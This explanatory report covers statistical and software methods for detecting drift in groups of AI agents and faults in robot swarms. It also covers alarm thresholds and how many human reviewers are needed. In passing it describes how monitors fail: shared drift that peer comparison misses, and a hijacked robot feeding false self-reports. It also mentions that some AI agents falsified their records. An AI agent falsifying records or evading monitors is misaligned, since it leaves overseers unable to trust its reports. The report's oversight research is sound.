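These individual tests work well if a few agents account for most of the change. If all 100 agents have moved by 0.3 standard deviations, the tests may not flag any of them, and the company should look for a shared cause such as a model update or a new note in the common file. Comparing the agents with one another won't help either, and the same limitation affects robots that look for outliers among their neighbours. One of the detectors that *SAIGuard* (2026) uses for comparison relies on an abnormal agent differing from the agents it communicates with, and there may be no such difference if they have all moved together.

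### Questioning agents from the outside

Companies often use agents whose inner workings they can't inspect. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) introduces the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS), a test that needs only the agents' inputs and outputs. Bridgeford and Helm presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

An observer puts the same *M* questions to every agent on each date and collects several answers to each question. Software embeds the answers and averages the embeddings for each question, which gives every agent a table *X* with *M* rows for each date. The distance between agent *i* on date *t* and agent *j* on date *t*′ is

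*D* = ‖*X*ᵢ(*t*) − *X*ⱼ(*t*′)‖

The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Software then represents each agent on each date as a point in a space with a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the calculated distances as closely as possible. This is like drawing a map from a list of distances between cities.

To test one agent, the method measures how far the agent's point has moved between two dates. It then runs a permutation test that shuffles the agent's answers between the dates and recalculates the point's positions.

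For a whole group, the method uses an energy distance:

δ = 2*D̄*(*t*, *t*′) − *D̄*(*t*, *t*) − *D̄*(*t*′, *t*′)

Here *D̄*(*t*, *t*′) is the average distance between the points of different agents on different dates, and the other two terms are the average distances within each date. If the group hasn't changed, its members are about as far apart across dates as within them, and δ is close to zero. If the average is 1.3 across dates, 1.0 within the first and 1.1 within the second, δ is 0.5. The test repeatedly swaps the two dates for about half of the agents, chosen at random, and counts how often the swapped data give a δ at least as large as the original. It can detect a change in the group's spread as well as in its average. It also needs much less computation than testing every agent, because it doesn't have to redraw the map after each swap.

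In simulations, the group test detected a small change about half the time with 10 agents and more than 95% of the time with 80. Its false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. The single-agent test had a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10%. Bridgeford and Helm brought this rate close to 5% by using half of the answers to draw the map and the other half for the test. Splitting the answers lowered the detection rate from 83% to 68% with 10 answers per question, but only from 97% to 94% with 50.

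Detection depended heavily on the choice of questions. In one set of simulations with 20 questions, the corrected test for single agents detected a change 79% of the time when it affected every answer. When a change of the same size affected only about one question in twenty, the test detected it 6% of the time, hardly better than chance. A much larger change on that one question was as easy to detect as a small change on all of them. A broad questionnaire could therefore miss an agent that changed its mind about only one supplier, so the company would need questions aimed at the drift it fears most.

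Bridgeford and Helm also tried the method on real data. They built 99 agents on the same small language model, each answering as a different member of the US Congress and drawing on that member's tweets. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the researchers asked the agents 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate), with 25 answers to each question. If the test worked, the answers about health should have changed most during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the answers about sweets should have shown no such pattern.

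For public health, larger changes tended to fall closer to the middle of that period, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (*p* = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 for general politics, which could be due to chance, and 0.01 for sweets. Four different embedding models ranked the changes in almost the same order, so the result hardly depended on the choice of model.

The control questions make this good evidence that the method can detect a real change in a particular area. But the model stayed the same, and the changes came from new tweets in the agents' databases. The agents did not talk to one another, although the politicians whose tweets they used did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would detect changes in agents that gradually influence one another during a shared task.

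The method also treats each answer as independent of earlier conversation, but the purchasing agents carry memory from one task to the next. They might answer a questionnaire as before and still place orders differently. Asking the questions also takes a lot of computing power. The congressional experiment used about 126 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work. A company could run such a test every week or after an update, but would still need a faster measure for daily supervision.

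### Combining twelve measures into one score

Abhishek Rath's *Agent Drift* proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four categories. The index uses records of agents' ordinary work.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (*C*) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests, stability of reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
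| Tool use (*T*) | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their settings |
| Coordination (*I*) | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed for a handover, how closely agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries (*B*) | 0.20 | Length of answers, new types of error, rate of human correction |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each category and adds up the weighted averages:

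ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is then calculated over rolling windows of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A single score is easy to follow but can hide a serious problem. If all three measures of coordination fell to zero while the others remained perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the alarm would not go off. If human correction alone went from perfect stability to zero, the index would fall by less than 0.07. A company could avoid this by setting a separate alarm for each category and using the total only as an overview.

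The evidence for the index is weak. All its main effects come from simulations by a single author, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in groups that had drifted. The comparison is also partly circular. Rath reports that groups with low scores needed more human intervention and had more conflicts between agents, but the score itself includes human correction and agreement between agents.

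*ADE-PRF* (2026) tests a similar idea on working agents. It combines 20 signals into a score from 0 to 100 and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. Over 15 days with six agent profiles, 99.65% of the forecasts by its best method were within 10 points of the later score. However, the score ranged over only 39 points and the period included just two episodes of decline, so the forecasts could be accurate on average simply because little changed most of the time. The results also come from the developers' own deployment.

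### Measuring whether a debate makes answers worse

Agents sometimes debate a problem over several rounds to improve their answer. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied how such debates can move away from the original problem and make the answer worse, which they call problem drift. Their measure, FOCUS, is the change in the quality of the group's answer from one round to the next:

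FOCUSᵣ = *M*(answer in round *r*) − *M*(answer in round *r* − 1)

*M* scores an answer from 0 to 1 against a known correct answer or a reference answer. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 from one round to the next, FOCUS is −0.2. Adding the values for all rounds gives the last score minus the first, so the total does not show a temporary fall if the group recovers.

In the main experiment, three agents running on Llama 3.1, an older open model, debated for seven rounds and voted on an answer after each round. Becker and colleagues report drift in 76% to 89% of debates on generative tasks, such as translation and paraphrasing, and in 7% to 21% on what they call high-complexity tasks. Their detailed results show a slightly lower minimum for generative tasks, 74.6% for summarising news articles.

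These rates include any debate in which quality fell at some point. The two groups of tasks are also scored differently. The score for generative tasks measures similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording can lower it. On multiple-choice questions, the score falls only if the group abandons a correct answer. The rates therefore don't show that debate is four or more times as harmful in translation as in reasoning. The last-round answer was worse than the first-round answer in 54% to 70% of debates on generative tasks and in 5% to 9% on reasoning and knowledge questions.

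FOCUS requires the correct answer, which a company usually doesn't have while its agents are working. The researchers therefore tested a language-model judge, DRIFTJudge, which compares the answers from two consecutive rounds and chooses the better one. If it chooses the earlier answer, it reports drift. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it detected 57% of the drops in quality and correctly reported no drift in 92% of the other rounds.

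Only 15% of the judge's drift alarms were correct, because quality rarely fell on the questions tested. Its overall accuracy was 91%, lower than the 98% or so it would have scored by never reporting drift. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so it may have made the same mistakes. A stronger model might do better. As tested, the judge could select debates for another check, but shouldn't stop a group by itself.

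The researchers also used embeddings to measure how far the messages moved from the wording of the task. This distance had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024). A group can discuss a side issue and still reach the right answer, or stay on topic and make an error. A test based on embeddings, such as TDKPS, can therefore show that agents have changed, but the company still has to find out whether their work has become worse.

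Measures of consistency have a similar weakness. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested single models on 100-turn conversations that required them to track changing facts, such as a budget or stock levels. When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Scores for consistency and logical coherence fell far less, and the similarity score for repeated answers rose. The coherence score, for example, is based on contradictions between consecutive steps, so a model that reasons consistently from a wrong stock figure can score perfectly.

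Şenol then applied CUSUM and four other detectors to such scores, with thresholds set on conversations in which nothing had changed. None gave reliable early warning across models. In the main setting, the detectors used averages over 20 turns, about as long as the collapse took, which may have contributed to the delay in detection. A single conversation also contained too little data for the monitors tested to detect anything but a very large fall. The models were older and relatively small, but the result is a good reason to pool data from many agents and to check some answers against known facts.

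The table compares the three methods, with separate rows for the debate study's measure and its judge.

| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it can miss | Validation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDKPS | Changes in answers to fixed questions, for one agent or a group | The same questions on each date, several answers to each, an embedding model | Topics outside the questions, effects of memory, whether the change is harmful | Simulations and one natural experiment with 99 agents |
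| Agent Stability Index | Changes in answers, tool use, coordination and errors | Detailed logs, including reasoning and human corrections | A severe change in one category | Simulation by a single author |
| FOCUS | Falls in answer quality between rounds | Correct or reference answers | Broken safety rules that don't lower the score | Ten tasks, two older models, and expert review of 170 excerpts |
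| DRIFTJudge | Apparent falls in answer quality | Answers from two consecutive rounds and a judge model | 43% of the falls in its test | One set of multiple-choice questions, where 85% of its alarms were false |

None of these methods is ready to be a group's only alarm. The purchasing company would do better to start with CUSUM on a few simple measures, such as spending and each supplier's share of orders. It could also use TDKPS for periodic tests and occasionally give the agents tasks with known answers.

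### Spread, convergence and the message network

Some changes can be seen only by comparing members with one another. Suppose the purchasing agents' average orders normally range from $200 to $600, with a group average of $400. If every agent began to order exactly $400 at a time, neither the group's average nor its total spending would change, but the standard deviation between members would fall to zero. The company would lose the benefit of having fifty agents judge the needs of fifty warehouses.

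A fall in the spread of agents' opinions doesn't prove that they influenced one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars and surveyed their opinions over 20 rounds. Among agents running on Claude Opus 5, the spread fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It also fell, to 0.14, in a control experiment where the agents answered the surveys without discussion. Among agents running on GPT-4.1, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it, so comparing only the start and end of the discussion would have understated the agents' influence on one another.

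The results changed when the researchers gave the agents firm opinions at the start. Without discussion, every Claude Opus 5 agent stayed on its original side, but after discussion only 60% did. Each condition had only a few repetitions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The company could still use a similar no-discussion control to separate influence from other causes, by running a few copies of its purchasing agents without access to the common file and checking whether their orders also converge.

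For text, software can measure how far apart the agents' embeddings are and how much each agent's answer changes from one round to the next. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that small changes between rounds can mean the group has settled on a shared error. An alarm that responds only to instability would miss such an error.

Measured drift also depends on the period and the set of texts compared. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that ideas within a single session spread out as the discussion continued, while ideas pooled from many sessions became less varied. The company would therefore have to compare orders or recommendations across many tasks, because the agents could debate a range of options each time and still keep choosing the same supplier.

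The company can test influence directly by giving agents a choice between meaningless labels, as in the experiment that Öz described. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses this test on groups of 2 to 32 agents and defines consensus as 90% agreement. Its protocol shuffles the labels so that agents don't agree merely by picking the first one. The agents might still share a preference for a particular label, so the company should compare the result with that of agents that can't communicate.

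Drift can also be measured in the network of messages between agents. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a group as a changing graph, with agents as points and their interactions as lines, and checks individual points, lines and longer paths for anomalies. The company could count active agents, new connections and the share of messages that refer to the most influential agent. Suppose each of the fifty agents normally accounts for about 2% of references to earlier recommendations. If one agent's share rose to 60%, the others might have begun to follow it, even if the total number of messages had not changed.

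Agents' choices of whom to listen to can also reveal whether factions are forming. In one experiment, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose which peers to hear. They calculated the average difference of opinion between an agent and the peers it dropped, minus the average difference between it and the peers it kept. A positive result means that agents prefer to hear peers who already agree with them. The result was 0.49 for GPT-4.1, whose groups remained divided, and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose groups moved towards agreement. Both patterns could be harmful in a group of reviewers, who may ignore a valid objection from outside their faction or drop one as the group converges.

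These measures cover only the channels the company records. If agents share files, the graph also needs a line from the agent that writes a file to each agent that later reads it. The company can draw these lines from access logs without reading the files.

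## Detecting faults and supervising robots in a swarm

The purchasing company can measure drift because its agents leave records in one place. Robots in a swarm often have no shared record, and each senses only its neighbours, so the only evidence of a fault may be what one robot sees another do. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2006) pointed out that researchers often claimed swarms were robust but less often tested the claim. Many engineers had thought the difficulty of detecting faults hardly mattered, because a swarm has spare robots and no leader to lose.

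### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested the claim with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to move together to an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense only whether another robot was blocking the beacon's light, not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference slowly moved the group towards the beacon. A robot that had not needed to avoid a neighbour for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the centre of the group, which kept the swarm together. The method needs at least five robots.

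The researchers then made some robots fail on the way and measured how long the others took to break free of them. The baseline in the table is the time the swarm would need to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
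| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot that has failed completely is only an obstacle to the others. A robot that has lost only its motors still sends out infrared signals, so its neighbours treat it as part of the group and keep turning back to it, which anchors them near it. In the six successful runs with two such robots, as many as three healthy robots still stayed behind with them.

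To estimate what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard reliability formula. If each robot is still working after time *t* with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of *N* robots are working is

*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*, and *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time before a robot fails. They set *M* to eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots. Because two motor failures among ten robots had often stopped the swarm, they assumed that it needs 90% of its robots.

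A larger swarm also takes longer to break free of a failed robot, because it is wider, and so has further to go, and because it moves more slowly. Both effects grow with the square root of *N*, so the time is proportional to *N*, at about 88 seconds per robot. The table applies the formula to three sizes.

| Robots | Time to break free | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
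|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the expected number, because twice as many robots can fail over a period twice as long. If the average time before a robot fails rises from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

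The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers tested only ten robots and the model treats every failure as the harmful type. The result also applies only to tasks that require cooperation. If each robot can do the job alone, such as by searching its own patch of ground, an extra robot is more likely to help. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust by default. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise notes that adding robots can't solve the problems that partly failed robots cause.

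### Missing flashes and wrong positions

A robot can look for faults in itself, but it can't report that its own power supply or computer has failed. The advantage of exogenous fault detection is that other robots or an outside observer can detect these failures.

The simplest approach is for robots to signal regularly that they are working. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, took the idea from fireflies that flash together. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) describes the method: each robot flashes a light at intervals and tries to synchronise with its neighbours. If a robot fails to flash when it should, a neighbour recognises it as faulty. A working robot can then grip the failed one and remove it.

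The method works on real robots, but it was tested only on complete failures. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) point out in *Bugs with Features* that a robot that can't move may still broadcast its signal. The robots that held Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm in place would probably have kept flashing. Checking for a missing signal therefore detects the failures that did little harm in that experiment but can miss the one that did the most.

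Millard's method checks movement instead. Each robot simulates its neighbour's control program to predict where the neighbour should go, then compares the prediction with what it observes. For example, a robot programmed to drive straight ahead at 5 cm a second should move 50 cm in ten seconds. If it has moved only 10 cm, something is probably wrong.

Small errors add up in such a simulation, especially when robots bump into each other, so the observer has to regularly reset it to the neighbour's real position. The observer also needs to know in advance how a healthy robot behaves. If robots learn new behaviour during the task, an observer with an outdated simulation could report them all as faulty.

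Shefi and colleagues deal with a more basic problem, which is that a moving robot with a camera can't easily tell its neighbour's movement from its own. They had robots stop briefly to look for neighbours that weren't keeping up, then avoid those neighbours after setting off again. But a paused robot can itself seem faulty, so pauses have to be short, and the robots don't treat every suspicion as certain. In simulation, this made the swarm much better at moving in order despite stalled members.

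### Finding the odd one out

When nobody can say in advance what normal behaviour is, robots can treat whatever most of their neighbours do as normal. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, developed a method of this type. Each robot watches neighbours within a metre and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one:

1. Has it had a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the last ten seconds?
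2. Has it had one between 15 and 30 cm away for most of that time?
3. Has it moved at least 7.5 cm, which is 15% of the distance it could have covered?
4. Does it change direction while moving more than 5% of the time?
5. Does it do so more than 5% of the time when other robots are near?
6. Does it do so more than 5% of the time when none are near?

The answers form one of 64 possible patterns. For example, a robot with dead motors would give "no" to the third question, while most robots in a travelling swarm would give "yes". Since one observer's sensors may be wrong, robots exchange their answers and use the majority answer to each question.

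Each robot then decides which patterns are normal using a simulation loosely based on the immune system. Every pattern attracts two types of simulated cell, one that attacks and one that prevents attacks. The protective cells can win only if a pattern is common, so the robot tolerates common patterns and flags rare ones. A robot counts a neighbour as abnormal if it has flagged that neighbour for most of the last nine seconds. In the tenth second, robots exchange votes. Once a robot has more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the result and passes it on, so the swarm decides collectively.

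The nine seconds are a compromise between false alarms and delay, so a swarm whose faults are dangerous could use a shorter period.

To answer the last three questions, observers use the suspect robot's own report of how it is turning, although they check that it has really moved. A faulty or hijacked robot could therefore affect half of the pattern by sending false reports.

Tarapore and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated e-pucks that spread out, gathered, moved as a flock, headed for a landmark or collected resources. They report timely detection with few false alarms. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) cites a later comparison with less favourable results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.80 to 0.85 for motor failures in a swarm that was spreading out. For complete sensor failure, it and two newer methods scored between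 0.4 and 0.7, perhaps because a robot that can't see may still move much like the others for a while.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen then tested the approach on seven real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019). In three common swarm tasks, the robots reliably detected several types of sensor and motor fault in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour. This is the best evidence here that neighbours can detect partial faults outside a simulation. But seven robots are too few to show how the voting would work in a swarm of hundreds, where most members never meet.

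### Gradual wear

In most of these tests, researchers suddenly disabled part of one robot while the rest worked normally. Real robots often wear out slowly, and O'Keeffe notes that dust and debris on motors and sensors are among the most common causes of failure in the field. A robot that detects gradual wear early can still drive back for repairs.

O'Keeffe's artificial-antibody model is meant to detect this wear. Each robot saves five-second samples of its own speed, rate of turning and power use. Every sample has a level that starts at zero. The level rises if the sample resembles the robot's own last 50 seconds and falls if it resembles what other robots have been doing. At each update it changes by

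*s*(1 + *k*₁*f*) − *k*₂*o* − *k*₃

where *s* measures the match with the robot's own recent behaviour, *o* is the sum of its matches with the other robots, and *f* is the best match with a library of earlier faults. A level above 1 raises an alarm.

For motor faults, *k*₂ is 0.3, *k*₃ is 1.2 and the best possible match scores 4. Without a fault library, a sample that no other robot shares can gain 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 in one update, which is enough to raise an alarm. If three other robots match it perfectly, the change is 4 − 0.3 × 12 − 1.2 = −0.8, and the model tolerates the behaviour. Real matches are less exact, but the calculation shows how faults can go undetected when a few robots wear out in the same way.

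O'Keeffe tested the model on simulated wheeled robots, rating their condition from 1 (perfect) to 0 (completely worn out). The best point to call a robot in was about 0.75. When one robot in ten had worn motors, the model typically detected the wear at 0.40 to 0.53 without a library and at 0.54 to 0.60 with one. Detection with a library was still later than ideal, but well before 0.3, when some robots could no longer get home. The model also identified which motor had worn out (left, right or both) in 87% of the real faults it tried to diagnose.

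In the final tests, swarms of 10 or 20 robots collected resources while all the robots wore out at the same time. The swarms collected 70% to 97% as much as they did when the experimenter called robots in at the best possible point. No robot with global positioning ran out of power away from the base. Results were worse when robots had to stay in contact with one another to know where they were. These robots often had to stand still and wait, which hid the wear on their motors.

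The fault library can also accumulate errors, because the model fills it with samples it flagged itself. A second round of learning sensor faults this way produced many false alarms. Anyone who builds such a library for a real swarm should therefore check the repaired robots to confirm which alarms were genuine.

### Faults that come and go

A loose connection or a brief loss of GPS may disappear before robots have finished watching and voting. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares messages instead of behaviour. The robots form a temporary hierarchy under a leader and pass position information from robot to robot. Before a fault occurs, each robot also sets up a backup path to the leader, choosing one with few steps and little congestion. It then compares the information that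 arrives by the two paths.

Some difference is normal, so the robot uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the difference would be with a fault and without one. Suppose the two reported positions usually differ with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a fault raises this to 20 cm. Assuming the differences follow a bell curve in both cases, a difference of 10 cm is more than 20,000 times as likely with a fault, while a difference of 4 cm is slightly more likely without one. If the test indicates a fault, the robot uses the backup path until the fault is gone.

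Oğuz and colleagues tested this on formations of 20 robots with moving leaders. They report high accuracy and few false alarms, and the robots still reached their formation despite intermittent faults. But the tests assumed a fault-free leader. If the leader sent a wrong position, both paths would deliver the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it. The same would happen if one source of interference affected both paths equally.

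### When most of the swarm has drifted

A method that looks for the odd one out works only while most robots are normal. Suppose ten robots should drive at 20 cm a second, and each reports a fault if its speed differs by more than 20% from the median of the other nine. If dust gets into the motors of six robots and they slow down together to 14 cm a second over several hours, the four normal robots report faults and the six slow ones do not.

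A healthy robot now sees three others moving at 20 cm a second and six at 14. The median is 14, so the robot appears to be 43% too fast and reports itself as faulty. A slow robot sees five others moving at 14 and four at 20. Its median is also 14, so it finds nothing wrong. The method flags all four healthy robots and none of the six slow ones.

With only four slow robots, the same rule would have flagged exactly those four. With five, it would have flagged all ten, which might have made someone suspicious. With six, it flags the other four, and the result looks like an ordinary minority of faults. If the base then took those four out of service, the remaining six would all agree with one another and the alarm would stop.

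O'Keeffe's simulations show a milder version of this. The model remained fairly stable with up to five of ten robots wearing out at once, but with six or more, false alarms for motor faults increased and correct detections fell slightly. In another test, between one and all ten robots suddenly deteriorated, and when most of them did, the model usually didn't flag it as a fault. This can be useful if the whole swarm has driven onto soft ground and slowed down as it should. But comparing robots with one another doesn't show whether the slowing is harmless or caused by damage.

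Voting doesn't help when the robots share a fault. Adding robots doesn't help either if they all work in the same dust, which is a case of common-cause failure. The swarm needs a reference that doesn't drift along with the robots.

O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, used fixed limits on power consumption, since a dirty motor draws more power before it slows down. Each of five simulated digging robots kept its last 50 readings and went for maintenance if the median exceeded the limit. For motor and digging faults, each robot's result didn't depend on the other robots, so all five could report wear at once. The method improved the swarm's performance and prevented robot failures in the cases tested.

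Fixed limits take more preparation. A robot carrying soil uses more power than an empty one, so O'Keeffe and Millard had to keep separate readings for robots with and without a load, and for one wheel or two. Someone also has to choose the limits, and a limit set on firm ground may be wrong on sand. Other outside references include a test drive past a fixed camera at the base and a recently serviced robot that stays out of the dust.

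An outside reference is more useful alongside the comparison with neighbours than in place of it, because the two disagree in informative ways.

| | Within the fixed limit | Outside the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to its neighbours** | Probably normal | A shared fault, or a change in the surroundings |
| **Different from its neighbours** | A local obstacle, or a healthy robot among drifted ones | Probably a fault in this robot |

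In the example, the four fast robots would be in the lower left of the table and the six slow ones in the upper right. The gate should then hold off on removing the four and have someone inspect one of the six.

Neither comparison will detect a hijacked robot that behaves normally. Bossens and colleagues describe a method in which robots must exchange cryptographic proofs of their integrity before they cooperate. It can detect an attack that has not yet changed a robot's behaviour, but it cannot detect worn motors.

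### How many robots one person can supervise

People will still have to make some decisions. In one method that Bossens and colleagues review, robots match symptoms with known faults and repairs, and ask a human operator only if they find no match. How many robots the operator can handle depends on how long each robot can work without help and how much attention it then needs.

Researchers on human–robot interaction estimate this number, called fan-out, as

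fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a search robot can work alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of instructions, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can manage, is 300/30 + 1 = 11, because the operator can attend to the other ten in turn while one robot works.

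This is an upper estimate because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time and that the operator switches between them instantly. If the operator needs another 20 seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time rises to 50 seconds and fan-out falls to 7.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a swarm that takes commands as a whole. An instruction to move north takes as long to give to 20 robots as to 200, so the number of robots is a poor measure of the operator's workload. The workload depends more on how often the group needs a new instruction and how long it takes to respond to the last one.

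Waiting can even improve the result, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a second command sent too early may disrupt it. The beacon experiment shows how hard it is to know when to step in. With one anchored robot, the swarm always broke free, but took 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 7 minutes. With two, it never broke free in four of the ten runs. After ten minutes without progress, an operator watching from above could not have told a slow recovery from a permanent halt.

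Experience suggests that one person can command a large swarm under favourable conditions, such as when the commander is trained and the exercise is planned. In field exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a single commander supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. These short overloads matter more if a fault happens during one.

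Even with group commands, faults limit how many robots one operator can supervise, because they affect robots one at a time. If each robot runs for an average of eight hours before failing, a swarm of 40 has a failure about every 12 minutes. If the operator needs five minutes to investigate each one, this takes about 42% of their time. In a swarm of 100, failures come every 4.8 minutes, so one person can't keep up. Automatic detection reduces this load only if it also diagnoses most faults correctly, since each false alarm takes time too.

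### What carries over to software agents

Partial failure is dangerous in both types of group. If a purchasing agent crashes, it stops placing orders, and someone will probably notice. An agent that keeps writing false claims about suppliers in the common file is more like the robot with dead motors and a working transmitter. The agent would pass a check that it is running, so the company also has to check whether its work is correct.

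The majority problem may be worse for software. Robots usually wear out at different rates, so for a time some remain healthy and can be compared with the rest, but a new model version can change every agent at once. The fixed baseline and the tasks with known answers are the software equivalents of O'Keeffe and Millard's power limits.

Other lessons depend on robots having bodies. A neighbouring robot can measure a robot's position directly, but supervisors often know what a software agent has done only from records, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. The closest equivalent to watching a robot move is checking an outside record, such as a supplier's invoice.

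Short range also protects a robot swarm, and software agents lack that protection. Tarapore's simulated robots could sense only neighbours within a metre, and the swarm in the beacon experiment could escape a faulty member by moving away from it. A robot that leaves the swarm no longer influences it. A software agent's message can reach the whole group at once, and anything the agent writes to a shared file can stay there after it has stopped, until someone finds and removes it. Many ground robots can also safely stand still when stopped, while a software agent may leave a payment half finished.

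## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding who must act

One operator can't keep up with a swarm of 100 robots if a robot fails every 4.8 minutes. Groups of software agents can be much larger, and a program can test every agent every hour, so even an accurate test will keep producing false alarms. Whoever builds the gate has to decide how much evidence should set off an alarm, who responds, how quickly, and what happens if nobody responds.

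### Why an accurate test still produces many false alarms

Suppose a company tests each of 1,000 agents every hour, and the test wrongly flags a normal agent 0.1% of the time. The company would run 24,000 tests a day and get 24 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in any hour is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

How much staff should trust an alarm also depends on how often agents drift. If one agent a day begins to drift and the test catches it, staff see 25 alarms a day, of which one (4%) is real. If one agent a month drifts, about one alarm in 720 is real.

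The company could raise the threshold. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for many tests, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To accept a 5% chance of any false alarm in an hour, the company would allow each test a false-alarm rate of 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%. False alarms would fall from 24 a day to 1.2.

The corrected threshold delays detection. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and drift raises an agent's score by three standard deviations. The original threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the normal mean, so a drifted agent crosses it in 46% of tests and the alarm comes after 2.2 tests on average. The corrected threshold is 3.89 standard deviations above the mean, so a drifted agent crosses it in only 19% of tests and the alarm comes after 5.4 tests on average.

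The company could instead require two signals to agree, such as an agent's spending and its pattern of messages. The figures in the table hold if the signals are independent and drift moves both by three standard deviations.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a day | Average hours to detect a drifted agent |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 24 | 2.2 |
| One signal, corrected for 1,000 tests | 1.2 | 5.4 |
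| The same signal in two consecutive hours, 0.1% each | 0.024 | 6.8 |
| Two signals in the same hour, 0.1% each | 0.024 | 4.6 |
| Two signals in the same hour, 1% each | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The last row is better than the first on both measures. Because a second signal screens out most false alarms, each signal can have a lower threshold and trigger sooner.

These gains depend heavily on the assumptions. If one in ten of the first signal's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a faulty log that both rely on, two signals with false-alarm rates of 0.1% each give 2.4 false alarms a day, 100 times the figure in the table. Two language models that read the same transcript are therefore a poor pair, and a supplier's invoice and the agent's own log are a better one.

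Drift may also affect only one signal. An agent that spends normally while sending strange messages would set off both alarms at the 0.1% threshold only by coincidence, after about 90 days on average. For the most serious violations, one strong signal should be enough.

Another correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of alarms that are false. It ranks the agents by p-value, smallest first. With 1,000 agents and a target of 10%, it finds the last agent on the list whose p-value is no more than its rank × 0.0001, then flags that agent and all those ranked above it. A single agent that stands out needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged, but if twenty stand out, 0.002 is enough. The procedure is therefore more sensitive when many agents drift together. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some types of correlation, but not all.

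Testing the group as a whole avoids most of the problem, because an hourly test at the same 0.1% rate would give a false alarm about once in 42 days. A group test can miss one badly behaved agent, so the company also needs individual tests, but it can set strict thresholds for them.

### How many reviewers the group needs

People must review the actions that the gate holds because it can't judge them, as well as respond to alarms. Suppose 1,200 agents each take one consequential action every ten minutes, which makes 7,200 an hour. If the gate sends 1% of them to people, 72 cases arrive every hour. At three minutes each, they take 216 minutes of work, so the company needs four reviewers, who are busy 90% of the time.

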